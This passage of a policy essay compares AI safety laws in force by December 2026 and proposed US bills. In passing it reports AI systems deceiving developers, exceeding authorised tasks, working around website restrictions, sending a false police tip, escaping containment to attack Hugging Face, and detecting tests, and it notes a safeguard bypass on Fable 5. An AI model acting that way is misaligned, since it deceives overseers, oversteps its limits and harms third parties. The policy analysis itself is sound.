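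The defence of lawsuits is most convincing for injuries like the one Scott Winters alleges. He knows which chatbot advised him and what happened afterwards, and OpenAI could afford to compensate him. If he wins, other developers will have a reason to improve their chatbots' medical answers. After a $1 trillion disaster, flexible judges could make it easier to prove who was responsible, but victims could not collect more than the company had. An article in Lawfare proposes treating AI products like medicines, with review before sale and lawsuits afterwards.

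## How much have the AI laws now in force added?

In the summer of 2023, American developers had almost no AI-specific duties, and China was the only large country with binding rules for generative AI. As of December 2026, the European Union (EU), California and South Korea also have laws in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the US government runs a voluntary testing scheme whose terms it keeps secret. Most of these laws require developers to document and disclose what they know about a model's dangers, but far fewer let officials keep a dangerous model off the market.

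### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, developers have had to document how their models work, give businesses that build on them enough information to do so safely, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who publish a model's weights under a free licence are exempt from the documentation requirement unless the model is among the most capable.

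The Act's stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A developer that meets these duties does not need permission to release its model.

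A code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. It is voluntary, but following it is the easiest way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and, normally by the release date, a report on each model's risks. If a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, the developer has two days to report it. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious injury or damage to property.

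For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone who broke these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and tell a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These measures are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

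The delay to the AI Act mainly affects rules on uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU postponed these "high-risk" rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by their own safety laws, such as toys. If a biased program rejects an applicant in Paris today, the applicant must therefore still rely on general discrimination and data-protection law, although the developer of the model behind the program already has duties under the Act.

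### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. When one of these large developers releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators took part. It must also publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, which results would make it act and what it would do. Every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. This reporting requirement is one of the few legal duties anywhere that cover models the public cannot use yet.

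The developer must follow its own framework, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. But the statute sets no minimum standard. The developer can choose lenient thresholds, or loosen strict ones later as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The statute defines four kinds of incident:

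- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

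Only the last of these can happen before anyone is hurt. Only the attorney general can seek fines, which are capped at $1 million per violation, or about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The statute also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. This may prove more useful than the fines, because officials have to learn that a company is hiding something before they can punish it.

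New York's RAISE Act uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as SB 53, and has closely resembled it since amendments in March 2026. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will also have to file information with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The legislature had passed a stronger bill in June 2025 that banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the ban's removal.

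### China and South Korea

China's *Interim Measures* for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to accept the registration before they launch, so China comes closer to licensing chatbots than any other country discussed here.

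A national standard sets out how to test these models. A company must prepare at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse. The standard lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy, but not the risk of a model escaping its developer's control. A separate government framework discusses that risk, but it is voluntary. The *Interim Measures* also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

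A Chinese provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities. Under general cybersecurity rules, network operators must report a significant incident within four hours, or within one hour if it affects critical infrastructure. Officials can order a service to suspend operations, and fines under the Cybersecurity Law can reach 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million).

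South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and send the results to the science ministry. They do not need approval before releasing a model. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

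### Executive Order 14409

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models. Instead, President Trump set up a voluntary scheme through Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. The scheme addresses the danger that a new model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities faster than anyone can fix them.

The order told the National Security Agency (NSA) and other bodies to design a classified test of cyber capability. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the NSA's director decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. If this works, officials can look for dangerous abilities, and the partners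 can repair their systems before criminals get the model.

The order gives nobody the power to block a release. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways the order could miss a dangerous model: a big developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short. The test for coverage also considers only cyber capability, so a model that could help design a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking might never qualify.

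The government finished its framework for this process by the 1 August deadline but two days later would not describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Most of what the public knows about it comes from leaks. According to sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. During the review, the developer limits its employees' access to the model and logs who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

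Those terms leave out two of the harder cases. The framework doesn't cover open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. A review just before release also comes too late to prevent accidents during development, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July.

The Federation of American Scientists (2026) proposes ways to strengthen the order in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It suggests that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, should check the assessments. It also wants public criteria for choosing trusted partners, because early access to the best models is valuable and nobody outside government can tell why some companies get it and others don't.

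Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on 1 September to obtain the framework and to learn which companies take part and what legal authority the government relies on (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal as of early November (*White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, 2026).

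The government cited national security among its reasons, under an exemption for classified information. But Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, had reported in August that only the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, not the framework itself. Either somebody classified the framework later or the August report was wrong.

Bot Mutiny reports that the government's list of withheld records includes 28 messages to AI companies, dated 25 June to 17 September, that identify partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The government was therefore already helping to choose who got early access more than a month before it finished the framework.

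### Three weeks without Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use either of two models. These were Fable 5, its most capable public model, and Mythos 5, a related model with stronger cyber capabilities. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

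Export controls are meant to regulate dealings with foreigners, but in this case they also kept a model from Americans, because Anthropic had no quick way to cut off foreigners alone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal framework plausible on its face but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an "export". A foreign customer receives only the model's answers if the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

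Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt that existing export controls cover remote access. The department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and Congress is considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if they already covered it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers sanctions law as an alternative and concludes that no single regime squarely supports the department's action.

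The facts were also in dispute. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Outsiders had no published standard for judging who was right.

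On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The commitments included a promise to detect and address security problems proactively, DW reported, citing a letter by the Commerce Secretary.

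The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this episode made the testing scheme "voluntary" in name only. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system in its headline. That seems right about the pressure on companies. On the same day that Anthropic got part of its access back, another developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners. A company in that position has little reason to risk refusing.

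The process was less orderly than a licensing system, which has criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal, and treats similar products alike. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. A court could also rule that the department never had the power, and developers could then decline the next request with much less fear.

### What each regime can do

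A regulatory regime for dangerous technology can help officials see a risk, set a standard for acceptable risk, stop a release that fails the standard, and provide a remedy when something goes wrong. The table compares how the rules do each of these as of December 2026.

| Regime | Seeing the risk | Setting a standard | Stopping a release | Providing a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents, incident reports and official tests | A general duty to reduce systemic risk, with detail in a voluntary code | Yes, within the EU | Fines of up to 3% of turnover |
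| California's SB 53 | Public reports, summaries on internal use, incident reports within 15 days | Each developer writes its own | No direct power | Fines of up to $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar reports, with incidents within 72 hours | Each developer writes its own | No direct power | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| China's *Interim Measures* | Assessment and registration before launch | Detailed, but mostly about content | Yes, for public services | Orders to correct or suspend a service, and fines |
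| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Risk assessments sent to a ministry | A general duty to manage risk | Only through orders to correct violations | Fines of up to 30 million won, after a grace period |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days' access, if the developer agrees | Classified, and only for cyber capability | No | None |
| US export-control order of June 2026 | None | None published | Yes in practice, for about three weeks | None |

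These laws offer victims little remedy. All the fines go to governments, and none of the rules gives people injured by a frontier model a new claim for compensation, so victims still rely on the lawsuits and insurance that general law provides. In the EU, that general law is about to improve under a revised directive that treats software, including AI, as a product for which the manufacturer can be liable without fault. The directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

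Some AI-specific laws do address everyday harms. On 28 October New York's governor signed a law that lists 12 kinds of unsafe chatbot feature, which operators may offer only to people they have confirmed to be adults. Bot Mutiny reports that the state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Such a rule is much easier to enforce than a duty to manage extreme risks, because officials can apply the list without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

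### The model that OpenAI shelved

Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer and users intend. According to the Journal, the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. If OpenAI had decided to release it anyway, how would the AI laws now in force have applied?

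The EU had the clearest power to intervene. The AI Office could have tested the model and, if officials had serious and well-founded concerns about systemic risk, told OpenAI to fix or withdraw it. But under the code, OpenAI's report on the model might not have arrived until around the day of release. Officials would then have needed time to read it, run tests and hear the company's side, while Europeans were already using the model. Any withdrawal would have applied only in the EU.

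In California, whether OpenAI could legally have released the model depends on the company's own published framework. If the alignment standard that the model failed was part of that framework, the release would have broken SB 53 and exposed OpenAI to a fine of up to $1 million. The attorney general might also have sought a court order under the state's unfair-competition statute. But if the standard was only internal, or if the framework allowed exceptions, the release would probably have been legal. OpenAI could also have changed the framework first and published its reasons.

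The federal scheme would have helped little, because it tests for hacking ability and a model can be deceptive without being exceptionally good at hacking. The Commerce Department could have tried another export-control order, but it would have had to explain how foreigners' use of a model that exceeds its instructions threatens national security. China's powers were irrelevant because OpenAI does not offer the model there.

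So no government outside China had a clear legal power to make OpenAI withhold the model from release. The company chose to withhold it, at a real commercial cost, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. This is decent evidence that a company's standards can sometimes bind it, but it is only one case, and the public cannot see how strict the tests were or whether earlier models passed narrowly.

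### How far company frameworks can be trusted

California and New York rely on developers' frameworks for their standards, and the EU's code also relies on them heavily. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. A company typically promises to add certain safeguards or hold a model back if the model reaches a certain capability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover and the thresholds they set. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well the frameworks work in practice.

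Such evidence would be hard to get. If a company follows its framework and nothing bad happens, that doesn't show whether the framework prevented a disaster or none was going to happen. The frameworks also depend on capability tests, and models have become more likely to detect when they are being tested, which could make the results misleading. A developer could sincerely follow every step and still release a model that should have triggered the strictest safeguards.

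Companies can also weaken their promises under competitive pressure. Since April 2025 OpenAI's framework has let the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. Both companies' main argument was that a careful developer who stops alone leaves the field to careless ones. But because companies can change their frameworks in this way, a law requiring them to follow those frameworks may protect the public least when competition is fiercest.

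The accord that Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed on 29 September would add checks on these promises. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers: the company's controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that hears from all of them. The accord is not binding, but if a company wrote its terms into the framework it publishes under SB 53, California could fine the company for breaking them. Voluntary promises could thus become enforceable without a new statute, although the company could later remove them from its framework.

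### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

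Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* reports that in July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent false information to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. The police learned its source about two months later and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

California's 15-day deadline almost certainly did not apply, though two months is four times as long. The tip caused no death, injury or catastrophe. Claude deceived the police rather than Anthropic, and a spam message is poor evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is also unclear whether a model as small as Haiku meets the statute's computing-power threshold.

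New York's 72-hour rule was not yet in force, and it would have had the same problems. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Executive Order 14409 does not require developers to report incidents. If the model had diverted detectives from a real suspect for a week, the argument for a duty to report would have been stronger, but under California's definition that duty would still have depended on injury or catastrophic risk.

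It may be sensible not to require a formal report for every piece of spam that an AI model sends, since officials could receive more reports than they can handle. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a better test of whether the definitions are too narrow. No injuries have been reported, so California's deadline would apply only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls and had shown a materially higher catastrophic risk in doing so. The EU code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the attack better, but it is unclear whether it covers experimental models that their developer has never put on the market.

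## What would stronger regulation look like, and what could it cost?

In June 2026, the main House proposal on frontier AI relied on published safety frameworks and fines. By early December, members of Congress had written three bills that would let the government block a dangerous model. The argument's third premise, that further rules would do more good than harm, is much easier to defend for some of these proposals than for others.

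*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. The table adds the year's other main federal proposals.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main new power | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and others | Fines for breaking safety duties | Discussion draft from June, followed by the FRONTIER Act |
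| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (D); Obernolte (R) co-led the first version | Emergency orders against a model | Introduced in July, revised in November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Orders to shut down or slow a model | Announced in July |
| Senate talks | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Blocking a release, plus a duty of care | No text published by mid-September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | A permanent ban | Introduced in September |
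| SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Blocking a release, and limits on the growth of capabilities | Outline in November, now a discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | A licence before release | Introduced around the start of December |

Congress had enacted none of these by 4 December. Any bill it has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

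### Compulsory audits

Under California's and New York's laws, officials mostly have to rely on a developer's word that it follows its own safety framework. A compulsory audit would have an outsider check whether it does.

The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also have made developers with more than $500 million in revenue publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The FRONTIER Act kept that approach but cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

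The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets out how audits would work in the July version of FRONTIER. The Commerce Department would first write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would write, publish and follow a framework that met them. Once a year, each developer would hire an independent auditor to check its compliance, and would publish the audit report with sensitive parts removed. Each violation could bring a penalty of $1 million per day. For a company that takes in $50 billion a year, that is less than 1 per cent of daily revenue, but the total would keep growing until the company complied.

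The main objection is that companies would choose and pay their own auditors. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning more from Enron for consulting than for auditing.

There is good evidence that auditors' conflicts of interest can be reduced. Factories in Gujarat, India, used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often falsely reported that plants met the pollution standard. In a trial that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, auditors worked at randomly assigned plants, drew their pay from a common fund and knew that someone would recheck some of their readings. They were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants polluted less. The FRONTIER Act lets companies choose their auditors, so an amendment adopting the trial's rules would probably improve it.

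Even an honest audit shows the public only whether a company kept its promises, not whether those promises were adequate. If OpenAI had loosened its framework before releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, an auditor could have found the company fully compliant, unless the government's minimum requirements prohibited the change.

Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, so some developers may face audits before Congress acts.

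### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private organisations to regulate AI developers. The government would set targets for outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator and obey its rules. The regulators would compete for clients by finding cheaper ways to meet the targets, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that missed them.

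Private regulation is meant to solve a staffing problem. Dickinson cites a federal watchdog's finding of "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise", caused partly by low government pay. A private regulator could match the companies' salaries and change its methods without a year of official rule-making.

If AI developers can choose their regulators, they have a reason to hire the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose which agencies would rate their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to bonds that later collapsed. The proposed safeguard is to threaten lenient regulators with the loss of their licences. This works when the government can measure failure, as it could with crashes of self-driving cars, but nobody can measure a regulator's record on catastrophes that have not happened. The government could instead plant flaws in test models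 and see which regulators find them.

The FRONTIER Act includes part of this idea. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which could see unredacted records at any time. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

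The act has no numerical target, though. These organisations would judge whether a developer had reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is $100 billion, so on a literal reading the model would pass if its expected benefits were $200 billion. Many people would find that unacceptable. Two honest evaluators could also estimate the benefits very differently, and developers would have an incentive to choose the more optimistic one.

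Lawsuits would not do much to keep the evaluators careful either. PolicyRisk, which tracks bills, notes that evaluators would have broad immunity, except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

### Approval before release

The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, in which a company may not release a model until someone with authority approves it. The SAFE AI Act would let companies release a model unless the Commerce Secretary blocks it in time. Federal safety standards and government evaluators working inside the companies would support that power. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published its outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

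Senate negotiators also discussed a blocking power, which companies could challenge in federal court, and a duty to design products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan reported that they disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts, while FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on private organisations.

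Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argued in 2024, before any of these bills, that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable AI systems and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared. Writing for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) makes a similar case in *Check Before Launch*, pointing out that the United States has long checked products that affect health and safety before they go on sale. No official has a clear power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model to Americans. An approval rule would fill that gap, the largest in American law, and would matter most for open-weight models.

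The biggest weakness of requiring approval before release is the test, since a general-purpose model has no single use to check and may behave better when it detects a test. A regulator that can't tell safe models from dangerous ones will approve dangerous models, hold up safe ones, or both.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a plan from OpenAI under which the government would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If the evaluators missed their deadline, the company could release the model anyway, so the rule's effect would depend on whether they could finish on time. Without a deadline, an understaffed office could delay a model's release indefinitely. Congress faced the same problem with drug reviews, and in 1992 it let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers. Approval became much faster, but the agency now depends on the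 industry for a large part of its budget.

Supporters can also reply that the United States already approves AI releases informally, without a law. On 8 July the administration cleared OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 broadly, after the limited release it had requested in June, according to reporting cited by the Center for American Progress. Members of Congress have objected to this informality. Four members asked the Commerce Department what legal authority and criteria it had used for its order against Anthropic's models (*Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). In August a group of senators wrote that rigorous and predictable evaluation needed a statute (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026).

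This is a strong argument for replacing secret approval with lawful approval, but it is less persuasive to anyone who thinks the government should not approve models at all.

### Emergency orders

An emergency power would leave companies free to release models but let officials step in if one proved dangerous. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order sooner, on a preliminary finding, but it would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Each violation could cost $10 million a day, or about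 7 per cent of daily revenue for the $50 billion company.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, reports that companies would also have to build the technical means to shut down, slow or suspend their models. This requirement could be as useful as the power itself, since Anthropic's only quick option in June was to switch off two models for everyone.

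An emergency order imposes no burden until an official issues it, so it delays far fewer useful models than licensing would. But it may come too late to stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face, or to withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of FRONTIER, responded to the attack by seeking rules on how companies contain their models during development (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Such rules would do more to prevent an escape than an emergency order issued after one.

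A president could also misuse the power. Dickinson warns that officials with wide discretion may punish opponents, and cites allegations that the tax authorities targeted conservative groups under President Obama and that President Trump's officials chose universities to investigate for political reasons. FRONTIER addresses this reasonably well. It would make its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so they could not use another law to avoid the hearing and the court. But the same clause could leave the government with less power than it has now if a serious danger fell outside the act's definition.

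### A dedicated agency

Stronger regulation would need people to write the standards, license the evaluators and read the incident reports. The Commerce Department already has a testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but no statute guarantees that it will continue. On 25 June a House committee approved a bill to establish the office in law, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). FRONTIER would add an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and the Sanders bill would create a Cabinet department, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

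A single office that received every incident report could warn hospitals on the same day that an AI agent attacked a code library.

The AI industry could capture a specialised agency, which would deal with perhaps a dozen companies, depend on them for information and lose staff to them. Congress could ban officials from joining a developer for a few years after leaving, though this would make it harder to hire experts. It could also limit the agency to frontier models and leave the uses of those models to existing regulators, so that the FDA would still decide whether a diagnostic tool was fit for patients.

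### A ban on superintelligence

On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Sanders' office, describes an agency that would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities, supervise the removal of those capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means dissolution.

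The ban addresses a danger that audits and approval might miss. If a model could escape during training, a check before release would come too late, and a company could not safely train the model to find out whether it would pass.

The ban's scope is much less clear. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* reports that, according to the senator's office, the ban would include systems that "surpass human intelligence" and systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. AI already surpasses nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but still makes mistakes that a child would not. An engineer facing 20 years in prison would need to know whether such a system surpasses human intelligence under the law. A ban in one country could also shift the work to another.

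As a narrower alternative, the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities, or the resources companies use to develop them, and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. An inspector could more easily check whether people still review a company's experiments than whether a model is superintelligent. However, most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too slow.

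### Why Dickinson expects new rules to fail

Besides defending general law, Dickinson opposes statutes written for a particular technology. He argues that lawmakers know too little to write good rules, that the largest companies end up shaping them, and that procedure then makes them hard to change.

The argument about knowledge comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the facts a central planner needs are scattered among millions of people, and that people could never write down much of what they know. Dickinson gives the example of alcohol. After at least a century of interest in the question, scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good for people, and a lawmaker would also need to know how much each drinker values it. He sees little hope that the same lawmakers can write wise rules for generative AI.

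This argument is a weak objection to audits, because an auditor asks the people who have the knowledge whether they did what they promised. It is a serious objection to requiring approval, because an official would have to predict what a model will do when millions of people use it. But some of the questions are technical and don't depend on anyone's tastes, such as whether a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The government may also know more than the developer about weapons and foreign hackers. Hayek's alternative was to let people learn by trial and error, which works only if society can survive the errors.

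Dickinson also argues that American agencies write rules slowly and rarely update them, because they have to support each new rule with layers of analysis and prepare to defend it in court. He therefore prefers broad standards, such as reasonable care, which judges can apply to new facts. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, unlike a speed limit, which is a rule.

Audits can keep up with changes in AI fairly well if a company can revise its framework and the auditor checks the latest version. Approval adapts less well. A fixed list of tests would soon be out of date, and a standard such as "unacceptably dangerous" would last longer but give a developer little idea whether its next model would pass. The Senate's proposed duty of care is the kind of standard Dickinson likes, although it would apply only to AI.

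### How companies shape the rules

Dickinson's main example of regulatory capture is California's 2018 privacy law. A property developer had funded a ballot initiative on data privacy, and legislators feared that voters would approve it. They hurriedly passed their own act, which included language from lobbyists and industry insiders. Large companies could absorb the costs of complying more easily than small ones. Dickinson concludes that the choice is between the status quo and "whatever Google might wish the law to be". By his own account, though, the act expanded users' rights and led other governments to consider similar laws, so it presumably went further than Google wanted.

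A closer example appeared in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Developers could pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

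Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. Anthropic said the draft reflected sensible policies that it had advocated openly since June. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company agreed to revise the bill after the criticism.

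The episode supports Dickinson's claim that companies will try to write their own rules, but it is weaker evidence that they succeed. None of the three bills under consideration in December would override stronger state laws, though the July version of FRONTIER would have. All three would also give the government more power than Anthropic's draft would. The bills could still become weaker before Congress votes.

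Capture would also work differently under audits and approval. A company can capture an audit by hiring a friendly auditor, though assigning auditors at random makes that difficult. An established developer has more to gain from capturing a licensing system, because a requirement that its rivals cannot afford to meet could be worth billions. FRONTIER reduces this danger by reserving its continuous evaluations for the very largest companies, so a start-up would not face them until it had grown into one.

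### What happened to a 1986 law against hacking

Dickinson's fullest case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to stop people from breaking into sensitive government and financial computers. The act made it a crime to use such a computer without permission or to "exceed authorized access" to it. In 1996 Congress extended the act to any computer used in interstate commerce, which soon meant every device on the internet.

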